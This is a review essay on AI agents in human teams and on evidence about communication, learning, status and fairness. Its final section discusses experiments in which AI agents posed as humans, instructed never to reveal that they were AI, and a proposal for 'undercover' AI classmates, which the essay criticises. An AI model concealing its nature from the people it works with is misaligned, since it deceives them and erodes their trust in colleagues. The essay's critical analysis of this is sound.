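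People can also contribute things the AI lacks. In a student project, they can handle the prototype, notice that a sensor gets hot, or learn from a technician that last year's team had the same problem. Many projects therefore have no meaningful "AI alone" score. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, so their averages may understate the value of working together on such projects.

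A stronger model is not necessarily a better teammate. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 current models in small teams where a scripted teammate caused a problem, such as withholding a fact or pressing for an unsafe shortcut. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone. Scores were still 20 to 47 points lower than in teams where the scripted teammate behaved well, and models of nearly equal general ability differed by up to 11 points.

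The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of the benchmark's tests of seeking and sharing information. They passed only 45% of the tests in which they had to bring back a colleague who held a key fact but had become upset and withdrawn. If an AI member failed in a similar way in a real team, the team could lose the knowledge of someone who already felt unwelcome. However, all the teammates were scripts or other models, so the benchmark does not show how these agents would affect people.

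### A company wants output, a course wants learning

For a company, the relevant comparison is with other uses of the same money and time. If one person with an AI produces three-quarters as many advertisements as two people, at similar quality, the company may prefer to put the two people on separate projects, each with an AI. If the AI produces equally good work alone, the company needs people mainly to supply missing facts, check the result and take responsibility for it. Similarity among the outputs is a minor drawback when the company needs one competent advertisement, but a serious one when it is looking for a new product.

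Learning eventually matters to companies too. In simulations of software teams described in the McCombs School of Business' *AI*, AI first made teams far more productive, but their performance began to decline after six months as their shared knowledge shrank. The timing depends on assumptions about how people and AI learn, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. But a team that stops developing its own expertise will find it harder to notice the AI's mistakes.

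In a course, a good design is a poor result if the students did not understand it. INSEAD Knowledge reports that chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they liked did better in training games but substantially worse when tested without it. The Decoder reports that in a study by Anthropic, programmers who left the whole task to AI finished fastest but scored 39% on a quiz about it. Those who used AI in ways that kept them thinking, such as asking questions about the code it had written, scored 65% to 86%. The programmers chose how to use AI, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway.

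*Llama Lima*, a September 2026 meta-analysis listed by Stanford SCALE, found that teaching with generative AI improved mathematics results by 0.57 standard deviations on average, so AI does not have to reduce learning. Learning depends on which part of the work the students still do. An instructor could have each student predict how a circuit will behave before the AI comments on it, then let the team build the circuit and see who was right. That would probably be slower than asking the AI for a finished design, and a company might reasonably object to the delay.

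## Does an AI member weaken communication between the humans?

Colleagues learn who knows what and whom they can trust by answering each other's questions and building on each other's suggestions. If an AI teammate takes over part of this exchange, a later prototype might suffer even if the AI improves the first one. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments by Nia Nixon's group at the University of California, Irvine, which had conflicting results.

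### Two experiments from one laboratory

The first is Choi and colleagues' classroom experiment, in which undergraduates ranked survival items in teams of either three students or two students and a GPT-4 agent. The researchers ran it three times in two classes, twice in person and once over Zoom, with 179 students in 74 teams.

The agent wrote like a leader. Choi and colleagues used a program that counts types of words, and the agent scored 76 out of 100 for confident, high-status language, while its human teammates scored 47. It used words like "we" and "our" more than twice as often as they did and seldom said "I". In many teams, it proposed a way to sort the items, set the priorities, and repeatedly asked the students to agree, and they replied with brief approval.

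The agent was less good at following the mood. When one team finished, a student wrote "fire", meaning they had done brilliantly, and the agent explained that fire cannot burn on the moon. Group Communication Analysis (GCA), which scores speakers from the meaning and timing of their messages, showed that the agent participated a lot but mostly repeated itself. Choi and colleagues call this profile "socially detached".

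The article's table gives an average of 30.6 words per message for the students who worked with the agent and 8.0 for the agent itself. But according to the text, the agent wrote the longer messages, and the significance tests are consistent with that, so the two figures were almost certainly swapped.

Students with an AI teammate scored slightly higher on responsivity (0.092 against 0.080) and social impact than students in all-human teams, but neither difference was statistically significant. They sent fewer messages, about 17 each compared with 22 in the human teams (p = 0.07), and their messages were a little shorter. Multiplying the averages gives very roughly 140 words per student with an AI teammate and 200 without one.

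They also used more words about people and social interaction (12.6% of the words in an average message, compared with 9.6%). Choi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the humans took on a more social role while the agent organised the work. But many students treated the agent as a "secretary", asking it to go over the list again or remind them what was left. Such requests to the agent also contain social words, so the word counts don't show whether the students became any warmer towards each other.

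In July 2026, Nixon, Choi and five colleagues published the second experiment, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), 80 undergraduates used text chat to discuss whether to send rescuers to a climber stranded on a mountain as a storm approached. Midway through, they learned that the climber had ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a route. They then had to consider what rescuers owe to someone reckless, as well as the danger of the rescue.

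Seventeen teams had three students each. In the other sixteen, two students worked with "Clever Lamarr", an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model. Its instructions were to behave like a fellow student and avoid the "happy to help" manner of a chatbot. It talked more than either student in all sixteen teams, but added less new information and conveyed less meaning per word.

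| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students and teams | 179 in 74 teams | 80 in 33 teams |
| Task | Rank survival items in 20 minutes | Decide on a mountain rescue in 18 minutes |
| Agent | GPT-4, empathetic and friendly | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a fellow student |
| Students' responsivity, with AI | 0.092 | 0.065 |
| Students' responsivity, without AI | 0.080 | 0.098 |
| Students' social impact, with AI | 0.09 | 0.068 |
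| Students' social impact, without AI | 0.08 | 0.099 |

This time, students with an AI teammate scored about a third lower on both measures than students in human teams, and both differences were significant. Their messages were as new, dense and consistent as those of other students. In other words, they still had ideas, but fewer of them led to further discussion.

Students with an AI teammate also reported less belonging, meaning that they felt less valued, accepted and connected (4.58 on average, compared with 5.27). This difference was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. They reported significantly lower status too, meaning a weaker sense that everyone had an equal voice and influence. In teams where the agent took up more of the conversation, students felt less valued (a correlation of −0.52).

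### What could explain the difference

An obvious suspect is the agent's talkativeness. The consultant Scott Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, argues that the cost probably came from putting a talkative agent with little to say into a new team without agreed roles. The first experiment makes this harder to believe, at least as a full explanation. Its agent was also the most active speaker on average, it also repeated itself, and the teams were also new, but the students' responsivity did not fall. (The first article does not report how much the students felt they belonged, so that part of the cost may have been there unseen.)

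The task is a more plausible explanation. GCA measures responsivity by how closely messages resemble one another. Messages about a list of survival items are similar whether or not anyone is listening, so GCA could easily miss a real decline in responsivity. In discussions of a moral dilemma, which has no such list, people show that they are following an argument mainly by taking up one another's reasons. If the agent gives a reason first, a student may respond to that instead of a classmate's.

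The agents also had different roles. Somebody has to keep the list, so the first agent's "secretary" duties may have left the students free to talk. Clever Lamarr was supposed to be a fellow debater and had less clerical work to take over. The models differed too, but it is hard to say whether that helped or hurt communication. Graffius notes that the researchers limited Clever Lamarr to 50 tokens (word fragments) per message, or around 40 words, so its messages cannot have been much longer than the GPT-4 agent's average of 31 words.

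The two scores may also measure different things. In the first experiment, a student's responsivity covers responses to all teammates, including the agent in a mixed team. A student who ignored her classmate but answered the agent attentively could still score well. If the second experiment counted only communication between the students, both results could be correct, because the first would not have measured communication between humans alone.

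Chance alone probably doesn't explain why the two experiments disagree. If the true effect were a fall of 0.033, as the second experiment found, the first would very rarely have shown a rise of 0.012, given how much its scores varied. But the experiments differed in task, model, instructions and perhaps scoring, so the results don't show which differences mattered. Testing Clever Lamarr on the survival task would be a simple way to start finding out.

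### How far to trust the second experiment

The most serious objection is that the AI teams had two humans and the others had three, so the missing student, rather than the agent, could explain some of the decline.

SmarterArticles counters that each student participated less in the AI teams, even though each person would be expected to talk more in a group of two than in a group of three. Whether they participated less depends on the measure. GCA scores participation relative to an equal share, so the scores in any team add up to zero. Students in all-human teams therefore average zero, and students whose AI teammate talks the most must average less than zero, however much they write. If the claim rests on this score, it shows only that the agent talked a lot. A message count would be more informative. In the first experiment, which used one, students with an AI wrote somewhat less.

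Nixon's team also looked for changes over time, using four tests centred on the moment when the students learned about the climber's recklessness. The tests found no change in the gap between the two kinds of team, and the researchers conclude that the harm is "immediate rather than emergent". With 33 teams, the tests could have missed a gradual change. Having one human fewer would also affect communication from the first message, so the timing does not rule out the main objection. Graffius suggests another reading, that students quickly recognised the agent's wordy style and adjusted to it.

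The researchers observed how much the agent dominated each discussion but did not control it. The correlation of −0.52 comes from only sixteen teams, so it is compatible with anything from a very strong relationship (about −0.8) to almost none. Causation could also run in the other direction. Two students who don't get along will write little and feel undervalued, and the agent's share of the conversation will rise even if the agent behaves no differently. Researchers could settle the direction of causation by randomly assigning some agents to post often and others to post rarely.

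Students may also report lower status simply because an agent talks more than anyone else. A student who says that influence was not equally shared may be describing what she saw, without feeling that her classmate thinks less of her.

The remaining objections concern how far the result generalizes, not whether it is correct. An eighteen-minute session among strangers is a poor model of a semester, in which students might learn to ignore the agent, give it a narrower job or come to rely on it for everything. A more capable model might also communicate less but more effectively. Graffius adds that the experiment had no strong measure of decision quality, so it is unclear whether the weaker communication led to worse decisions.

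Experiments that kept the number of humans the same are less worrying. Parisi's groups wrote almost as many messages with an AI facilitator as without one, and a shared facilitator led Córdova's groups to reveal more of what they knew. *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) found no significant difference in how much or how evenly people wrote, even when an AI replaced one person in a group of three. These results show that people can keep talking to each other when an AI joins the group, but they don't show whether people took up each other's ideas less, and the facilitators had a different job from Clever Lamarr's.

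The second experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a team loses something when this kind of agent replaces a third student, but much weaker evidence about a team that keeps all its members and adds an agent.

### The AI's words in other people's mouths

An AI may influence what people say to one another even when they talk as much as before. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested this in two experiments.

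In the first, 97 people used ChatGPT to write replies to five customer complaints. Hidden instructions made the chatbot warm and empathetic for some and formal for others. Each person then spent about five minutes discussing the task face to face with an interviewer, who did not know which version the person had used. The two versions exposed people to different words. "Sorry" came up in 35 people's sessions with the empathetic chatbot and 3 people's sessions with the formal one, while "regarding" came up in 3 and 32, respectively.

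The researchers counted how many words in each of a person's remarks had also appeared in that person's session with the chatbot. People who discuss complaints will use words like "response" and "please" anyway, so the researchers repeated the count with sessions from people who had used the other version. The average overlap was 3.00 words with a person's own session and 2.79 with someone else's (p = 0.02). The difference is about one extra word in every five remarks, and it remained when the researchers removed all remarks that mentioned the AI.

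This effect is real but small, and it seems to concern wording more than thinking. Before and after using the chatbot, participants wrote down how a customer service team should handle complaints. In the planned analysis, the version of the chatbot they had used made no significant difference to what they wrote. No one in this experiment worked in a team, although the interviewer asked people to imagine one.

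The second experiment did involve teams, with 69 people in 20 groups of three or four. Each team spent 40 minutes on a video call working out the rules behind a set of cursed treasure chests. An "AI Puzzle Master" gave them a spoken clue every five to seven minutes, but the clues were recordings and it could not answer. Some teams heard helpful clues and others heard useless or misleading ones, in either a human-sounding or a robotic voice.

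Teams picked up the assistant's vocabulary. After it named something, the share of mentions that used its term rose by about 6 percentage points, compared with things it had not named at that stage. The rise was 15 points when the assistant was helpful and sounded human. One team called the gems "diamonds" in all seven mentions before the assistant said "gems", then used "gems" in all of its next eight, even though the clue was no help. Another team trusted its assistant but kept saying "heartbreak" for the curse the assistant called "quadruple bypass".

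Teams also talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, which is the effect a clue is meant to have. A written note would probably do the same, and Riedl and colleagues concede that static instructions would probably influence people in similar ways. They worry that AI produces far more text, which varies each time, so nobody can check it all beforehand as they would an instruction sheet.

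The cohesion results are the most interesting but the least certain. Teams with the misleading, human-sounding assistant seldom said "we", which can be a sign of weak group identity. Teams with the misleading, robotic one showed the strongest signs of cohesion. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people can easily treat an obviously robotic voice as an outsider, and that a useless outsider can unite the team. Similarly, the two Irvine students whose agent misunderstood "fire" both ended up laughing at it.

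But each version of the assistant was tested with only five teams, and a count of pronouns is an indirect measure of how teammates feel about one another. The researchers also report that the assistant changed how much members agreed about their team's strategy, but the statistics for this are inconsistent. An F value of 5.5 with the stated sample would give a p-value of about 0.002, not the reported 0.041. The test also treats 69 people as independent, although they worked in 20 teams.

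The experiment shows that different kinds of AI affect teams differently, but because every team had an assistant, it cannot show whether having one strengthens or weakens communication between the humans. It also raises a problem for the Irvine scores. If two students both adopt an agent's vocabulary, their messages become more alike, and GCA may count this as responding to each other when both are echoing the agent. That could have hidden a decline in students' responsiveness to one another in the survival exercise.

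*Coordinating Minds*, a poster presented at a conference in Los Angeles in April 2026, compared undergraduate teams with and without an AI. The researchers assigned students at random and had them solve a structured problem by online chat. Students in human-only teams reported learning more from one another and considering everyone's ideas more fully, while teams with an AI agreed more on the final solution. These are the students' own impressions, and the abstract doesn't give the number of teams or the size of the differences.

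The combination is still plausible, because an agent that keeps proposing answers and asking whether everyone agrees, as the GPT-4 agent did, will tend to make the team agree sooner. Whether that is good depends on what the team has not yet discussed. In a hidden profile task, where each member holds different facts, teams miss the right answer by agreeing too early.

### Asking the AI instead of a colleague

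An AI does not have to join the team's chat to affect how colleagues communicate. They may simply take their questions to a private assistant. BetterUp Labs, the research arm of a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed just over 1,000 full-time desk workers in the United States about this. SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026) gives some of the results:

| Statement | Share of workers |
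|---|---|
| AI takes a teammate's place when I need quick information | 83% |
| AI takes a teammate's place for a routine conversation or check-in | 37% |
| I habitually go to AI rather than to colleagues | 20% |
| Teammates come to me less because they ask AI first | 49% |

*AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026) summarises an October 2026 *Harvard Business Review* article about what appears to be the same survey. The more people turned to AI instead of a teammate, the less they trusted one another and the worse they coordinated. Werdmuller puts the drop in both at 20% or more.

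The word "drop" suggests that trust was once higher in these teams and that AI lowered it. A survey that compares people with different habits cannot establish this. Someone who already distrusts her colleagues, or whose colleagues are slow to help, has good reason to ask a chatbot instead. Remote work could also produce the pattern if people who rarely meet trust each other less and use AI more. Even the last figure in the table is partly guesswork, because workers can notice that they get fewer questions but can't easily know why.

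In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI use itself makes people turn to others less. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Most participants used AI mainly to get things done rather than for company.

Participants who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who did not (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using it. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI.

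The survey suggested the same displacement, but this study randomly assigned its participants. It doesn't confirm the claim about trust, because the participants weren't members of one team and loneliness is different from confidence in a colleague. They also knew they were giving something up, and some may have made a special effort to make up for it. The result could also differ if everyone in an office stopped using AI at once, since each person would have more people to ask and more questions to answer.

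Some questions can also move to a chatbot without harming the team. An engineer whose colleagues interrupt ten times a day for the same file path may be glad that they now ask a chatbot. Questions about why a design failed are more useful to ask a colleague, because the answer often leads to a conversation about something else. Werdmuller suggests making it normal for a team to ask for help, for example by asking in a channel that everyone can see. This would best suit people who are confident that nobody will think less of them for asking.

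### Would underrepresented members lose more?

There are reasons to expect an AI member to weaken communication between the humans. According to expectation states theory, members give more attention to those from whom they expect more. If an agent takes some of a team's attention, the people who had the least may lose their share first. Two engineers who already respect each other will keep talking despite the agent, but a woman whose suggestions depend on a colleague pausing to ask what she meant may lose that chance because the agent speaks first.

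Private assistants could have a similar effect over a longer period, because people gain standing partly by being useful to their colleagues. SmarterArticles quotes a manager at a building materials company who said, "No one really asks me anything anymore. They just ask Copilot." An established manager can cope with this, but a new engineer from an underrepresented group may need those small requests to show what she knows. If they never come, nothing corrects the low expectations her colleagues started with.

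There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Someone who fears that asking a basic question will confirm a stereotype can ask an AI instead and join the discussion better prepared. If one man does most of the talking in a team, an AI agent might take up more of his time than anyone else's. And a woman whose colleagues already ignore her has less of their attention to lose to an AI.

It is not possible to tell from the experiments which of these possibilities is right. Both Irvine experiments gave everyone random nicknames, which removed the cues that lead people to treat a woman or a Black student differently. In the second, as Graffius points out, only three of the students with an AI teammate were men, so the researchers could check their results among women but not compare women with men. The findings are therefore mostly about women whose gender was hidden in the chats and who were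 seldom outnumbered. Riedl's puzzle teams were 59% female, and the article does not report whether the assistant affected women and men differently. *Coordinating Minds* examined how inclusively teams considered ideas, which is closer to the issue, but its abstract does not specify whose ideas they were.

A suitable study would have to compare members within each team. In an invented example, adding an agent lowers the average social impact of three engineers, two men and a woman, from 0.10 to 0.08. Each may have fallen to 0.08, or the men may have stayed at 0.10 while the woman fell to 0.04. The average is the same in both cases, but only the second is unfair. Choi and Nixon warn that aggregate measures can hide such inequity. The researchers would also have to score the agent's responses to the woman separately from her colleagues' responses.

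They would also need many more teams than the two Irvine experiments, which had 107 between them, including 33 in the second. A simple comparison would need about 500 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting that the negative effect is half a standard deviation larger in teams with only one woman than in other teams.

A study would need fewer teams if each one worked both with and without the agent, in random order, because the researchers could then compare every team with itself. Parisi's charity experiment used this approach. It would also keep the number of humans constant, which avoids the main objection to the second Irvine experiment. However, a team that works with the agent first may carry habits or vocabulary from that session into the next. The researchers could check for this by comparing teams that met the agent first with those that met it second.

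## Can an agent's voice, persona or role make discussion fairer?

Designers seldom choose who joins a team, but they do choose the voice, persona and role of its AI member. Some researchers hope the right choices could support a member whom the others overlook. They have tried giving the agent a woman's or a man's voice, making it supportive or contrarian, and having it speak up for a junior colleague.

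### A woman's voice for the only woman

The only woman in a team might feel less alone if the team's AI agent sounded like a woman. Hwang and Won (2024), in *The Sound of Support*, tested this with 178 people recruited online and put into 60 teams of three. Half the teams had one woman and two men, and half had one man and two women. Each team met on Zoom and had ten minutes to think of ways to save water or energy, and fifteen minutes to decide which of five employees to promote. An agent with a female voice joined one task and an agent with a male voice joined the other, in random order. The agent appeared on screen only as an animated shape.

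Hwang controlled the agent by playing recordings of lines that ChatGPT had written in advance, about one for every three turns the humans took. Each line added an idea or an argument. If no recording suited the moment, the agent replied that it did not understand. Participants still believed it was an AI. Both voices used the same script, so a difference between them should come from the voice alone. But with only recordings, the agent could not ask a quiet woman to say more about her idea. An agent running on a current voice model could, so repeating the experiment with one would better test today's systems, though its words would vary from team to team.

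The agent's voice made no significant difference to how much participants as a whole talked, how many ideas they had or how they rated the experience. An agent that matched a person's gender did not help lone members more than others. Hwang and Won found differences only when they analysed women and men separately.

| | The only woman in a team | The only man in a team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the talk | Lower than for women in the majority, with little difference between voices | Higher than for men in the majority, especially with a female voice |
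| Number of ideas | Higher than for women in the majority, especially with a female voice | Lower than for men in the majority, but higher with a female voice than a male one |
| Feeling marginalised | More than women in the majority | No such increase |
| Opinion of the agent | Better than among women in the majority, and best for a female voice | Worse than among men in the majority, with no preference between voices |
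| Sense of workload | No heavier than for women in the majority | Heavier than for men in the majority, especially with a female voice |

People's behaviour therefore did not match their feelings. Lone women felt more marginalised and spoke less, yet they produced more ideas. Lone men talked more but contributed less. According to the article's abstract, lone women talked more with a female agent and lone men became talkative with a male one, which conflicts with two of these results. The table uses the detailed results.

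The evidence that the female voice caused the extra ideas is thin. The key test compared people in the majority, lone members whose agent's voice matched their gender, and lone members whose agent's voice did not. It could have given a significant result simply because lone women and lone men differ from the majority in opposite ways, which Hwang and Won had already found. They do not report directly testing whether lone women had more ideas with a female voice than with a male one. Each team brainstormed only once, so that comparison would involve about fifteen women with each voice. Every team also had an agent, so it is unclear whether a female voice encouraged women or a male voice discouraged them.

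The agent's voice seems to have helped least among women who reported severe marginalisation in the past, who might need the help most. The number of ideas they had hardly depended on the agent. Men with a similar history had more ideas when they were the only man and an agent was present, whichever voice it had, but this result was only borderline significant (p = 0.086).

Dasgupta and colleagues found that women in evenly split engineering groups were less worried than lone women but no more active, so even adding another real woman may not be enough to change how much a lone woman takes part. If people count a female-sounding agent as a woman, adding one to a team of two men and one woman makes the team evenly split, so a large effect on participation would be surprising.

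### Does the voice rely on a stereotype?

Hwang and Won explain their findings by suggesting that a lone woman responds to a female-sounding agent partly as she would to another woman, because it is similar to her in a way the men are not.

A less appealing explanation is that people expect a woman's voice to be helpful and undemanding, and years of female-voiced assistants may have strengthened that expectation. The results for men fit this explanation better. If similarity explained the effect, lone men should have had more ideas with a male voice, but they had more with a female one. A stereotype of women as supportive could encourage both lone women and lone men. The numbers are too small to tell which explanation is right, and participants in general did not show any such benefit.

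It matters which is right, because a stereotype that helps in a ten-minute brainstorm can do harm over a semester. Besides offering ideas, the agent read out the instructions and kept time. If a female voice does this work every week, it may strengthen the belief that women belong in supporting roles, as some of the professionals in Duan's interviews feared. Hwang and Won acknowledge the danger of linking women with assistants, and gave their agent no name or human figure.

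The idea is also hard to extend beyond gender. Few people would welcome an agent given a Nigerian accent to match the only Nigerian engineer on a team. A matching voice addresses the lone member's sense of isolation but doesn't change the colleagues who cause it. Participants' opinions of their human teammates did not depend on the agent's voice. Hwang and Won call such agents a temporary remedy and argue that more diverse teams are still needed.

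### Supportive and contrarian agents in disguise

An agent's manner may matter more than its voice. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 905 people in online groups of three. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to rank items for surviving a winter plane crash, discuss whose life a self-driving car should protect, or invent a film plot. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AI agents.

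Supportive agents praised suggestions and worked towards agreement, while contrarian agents questioned suggestions and raised objections. Participants did not know that any teammate might be an AI. The agents wrote casually, made occasional typing errors and were instructed never to reveal that they were AI. Afterwards, participants correctly identified 31% of the AI teammates but also mistook 28% of the human teammates for AI, so they did little better than chance.

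The table gives the effects in standard deviations, relative to groups of three humans. Raters scored the quality of the discussions without knowing which groups had agents.

| Group | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans and a supportive agent | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.59 |
| Two humans and a contrarian agent | −0.67 | −0.86 |
| One human and two contrarian agents | −0.88 | Not significant |

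These comparisons replace a human with an AI, so having one fewer human could account for part of the differences. But groups with one supportive agent had as many humans as groups with one contrarian agent, so the gap in safety between them, about 0.8 standard deviations, must come mainly from how the agents behaved.

It is less certain that the effect holds for every kind of task. Yan and colleagues present it as general, but their statistics match a comparison of about 65 groups, which is roughly how many did any one task under two of the conditions. The results may therefore come from a single task, probably the film plot, where the median safety score was 35 out of 49 with one contrarian agent and around 40 with supportive agents.

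The ratings of discussion quality also need caution because raters scored the whole group's chat, including the agent's messages, for engagement with one another and for bringing ideas together. An agent told to encourage people and seek agreement will raise that score through its own messages, and one told to object will lower it, even if the humans behave no differently. Psychological safety is better evidence of an effect on people because participants reported it themselves.

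Softer wording might not solve the problem. The contrarian agents used fewer positive words and more negative and moralising ones, but these differences explained little of the fall in safety. Timing and turn-taking, which Yan and colleagues suggest as possible causes, seem unlikely to be responsible because both kinds of agent followed the same timing rules. People may feel less safe when a teammate keeps disagreeing with them, however it phrases its objections.

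The experiment also cannot show how an agent's manner affects underrepresented members, because everyone appeared in the chat as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The researchers call these names neutral, but all three are men's names, and half the participants were women. A woman whose teammates know her gender may have more reason to take constant objections as a judgement on her ability.

### Better reasoning or borrowed answers?

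*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* looks more closely at the survival task, with 212 people in 92 groups. Its data probably come from the same experiment, because both articles describe the same names, timing rules and pilot study, and both report ranking results from 60 people with one supportive agent and 60 with one contrarian agent. They should not, therefore, count as independent confirmation of each other.

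The agents barely changed the balance of participation. On a scale where 1 means that everyone wrote the same number of words, the median was 0.87 in human groups, 0.89 with a supportive agent and 0.88 with a contrarian one. A rule that stopped agents from posting more than three messages in a row without a reply may have helped keep participation balanced. An agent still wrote about 180 words per discussion, while a typical human teammate wrote roughly 100 to 120.

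To examine reasoning, coders classified 3,160 messages by what each contributed. In groups with a contrarian agent, new proposals and disagreement more often occurred close together. In groups with a supportive agent, requests for input more often occurred close to messages that combined people's ideas. But the coders seem to have included the agents' own messages, so a group could look more argumentative because its agent was instructed to argue.

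The link between reasoning and learning is more informative because it concerns each person's own messages. Participants ranked twelve items alone before and after the discussion, and the researchers added up how far each item was from its place in an expert ranking. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 72, and random ranking would average about 48. Participants began at 46, so most of them knew very little about the problem.

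| Group | Average error after the discussion |
|---|---|
| Three humans | 43.2 |
| Two humans and a supportive agent | 37.3 |
| Two humans and a contrarian agent | 32.5 |

People did better afterwards when more of their reasoning correctly applied a principle to the situation, such as by explaining why steel wool helps to light a fire. Their error was about 1.6 points lower when the share of such reasoning was ten percentage points higher. Neither how much people wrote nor how evenly the group shared the discussion predicted their scores.

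Contrarian agents appear to have helped most, and *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* attributes this to productive disagreement. The agents may also have known the answers, since the exercise was in print by 1987 and the training data for GPT-5, the model they ran on, may well have included the expert ranking. An agent that rejects every poor choice reveals much of that ranking, and participants could have copied it without understanding why it was right. In the larger dataset, people who worked with two supportive agents also improved significantly more than people in human groups, which suggests that the agents' knowledge mattered as well as their dissent. Asking participants to solve a second survival problem alone, with different items, would have shown how much they had learned.

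A contrarian agent can therefore improve people's answers while weakening their sense of safety. The experiment does not show how often both happen together, because the gain in accuracy comes from the survival task and the clearest fall in safety may come from another task. If they do occur together, the result is bad on balance for a member who already hesitates to speak, because she may rank survival items better but be less willing to object the next time her colleagues overlook a fault.

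### Speaking up for a junior colleague

An agent can also direct its disagreement at the people with the most power. Groups have long appointed a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the majority. This person often doesn't believe the objections and may become unpopular for making them, whereas an AI agent has no standing in the group to lose.

In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed an agent that can pass on objections from group members who are afraid to disagree. A member sends the agent a private message, which it rewrites and posts as its own view. When it has no message to pass on, it writes an objection itself. These regular objections are meant to keep the others from realising that one of them disagrees. The article does not test the system.

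The same researchers then tested how people responded. They put Korean adults into groups of four for text chats about whom to promote and which contractor to hire. They randomly assigned three members of each group to be "seniors", whose instructions favoured safe choices, and one to be a "junior", whose instructions favoured bold ones. The seniors would supposedly decide whether the junior earned a bonus, but everyone received the same pay. By "minority" the researchers mean the junior's rank and opinion, and they did not study gender or ethnicity.

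In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used 12 groups to test a version of the agent that raised only its own objections. About every eight human messages, it acknowledged the majority's view and asked a question that challenged it. Both juniors and seniors were more satisfied with the process and the decision when they worked with the agent than without it. Psychological safety did not change significantly.

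*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 groups. Twelve had the agent that raised its own objections. These are probably the 12 groups from the earlier article, because the juniors' safety scores are identical. The other twelve had an agent that could also pass on the junior's views, a feature only the junior knew about. Every group also did one task without AI. The table shows the juniors' average answers on seven-point scales and how much they typed.

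| | No AI | AI raises its own objections | AI also passes on the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The go-between made juniors feel less safe, although its designers intended it to make them feel safer. The "No AI" column also includes juniors from the other groups, so the apparent small fall in safety with the simpler agent is misleading. According to the earlier article, the juniors who used the simpler agent had scored 3.67 without it.

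The group does not seem to have given the junior's view more weight either. Juniors who had the go-between rated their influence at only 2.42. Decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time across the experiment, though Lee and colleagues do not report this figure separately for each kind of agent. Seniors could see that the messages came from an AI, and some dismissed them for that reason, with one saying, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

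The junior lost nothing when the seniors ignored an objection that the agent had invented, but when they ignored one that the junior had sent to the agent in private, the junior watched their own opinion fail and could not defend it without revealing that it was theirs. Juniors also had to follow the group chat while writing to the agent, then wait for its next turn, and the conversation could have moved on by the time it posted.

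Lee and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the go-between increased participation but reduced safety. The evidence for the increase is weak. Juniors sent no more messages than before, and although they typed more characters, the rise was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each agent was tested with only twelve juniors, so all the differences are imprecisely estimated, but the fall in safety is large and matches what juniors said in interviews.

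### Why one kind of dissent felt safer

Contrarian agents reduced safety in Yan's groups, but the agent that raised its own objections in Lee's groups did not. The two cases differed in several ways at once.

| | Contrarian agent | Devil's advocate agent |
|---|---|---|
| How it appeared | As a human teammate | As an AI |
| Whom it challenged | Anyone | The majority |
| How it disagreed | Often bluntly | With a question, after acknowledging the other view |
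| Share of messages | About a third | About one in nine |

Whom the agent challenges could matter most to a low-status member. When an agent questions the seniors, the junior gains an ally, and one junior was glad not to be the only person who stood out. If the agent contradicts everyone, a hesitant member has one more person or program to argue against. Labeling the agent as AI could matter too, because people may dismiss criticism more easily when they know it comes from software. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so any of them could explain the difference.

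A devil's advocate agent could possibly offer the benefits of dissent without the drawbacks, but these experiments do not test whether it would. The evidence for better answers comes from the blunt, disguised agent, while it was the polite, labelled one that kept the atmosphere tolerable. Lee's tasks had no correct answer, so they cannot show whether the agent improved anyone's reasoning.

### Hiding the agent, or hiding the author

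Yan's team concealed that the agents were AI because people who know they are talking to an AI may behave differently. An ethics committee approved the study, the researchers revealed the deception at the end, and nobody complained. Briefly deceiving paid adults and then explaining the deception is a common compromise in psychology.

*Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* goes further and proposes "undercover" co-learners as a design for education, on the grounds that students will judge a peer's ideas on their merits if they do not know the peer is an AI. But students in a course have to work together for months. If an undercover "Bob" rejects a student's suggestions every week, she may conclude that her classmates think little of her and hold it against a real person. If students learn that some classmates are secretly software, they will also start to suspect the others. People in Yan's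 experiment already mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AI, and a student who writes stiff, formal English might attract the most suspicion.

Concealing that an agent is an AI may also be illegal. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act generally requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Yan and colleagues argue that disclosure is not enough, because an agent's manner affected people whether or not they had recognised it as an AI. Their experiment supports this only weakly. Participants received no reliable label and detected the AI at close to chance, so even among those who guessed correctly, few really knew. This left little basis for comparing people who knew with those who didn't. A proper test would tell some groups at the start which member was an AI and leave others uninformed, while keeping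 the agent's behaviour the same.

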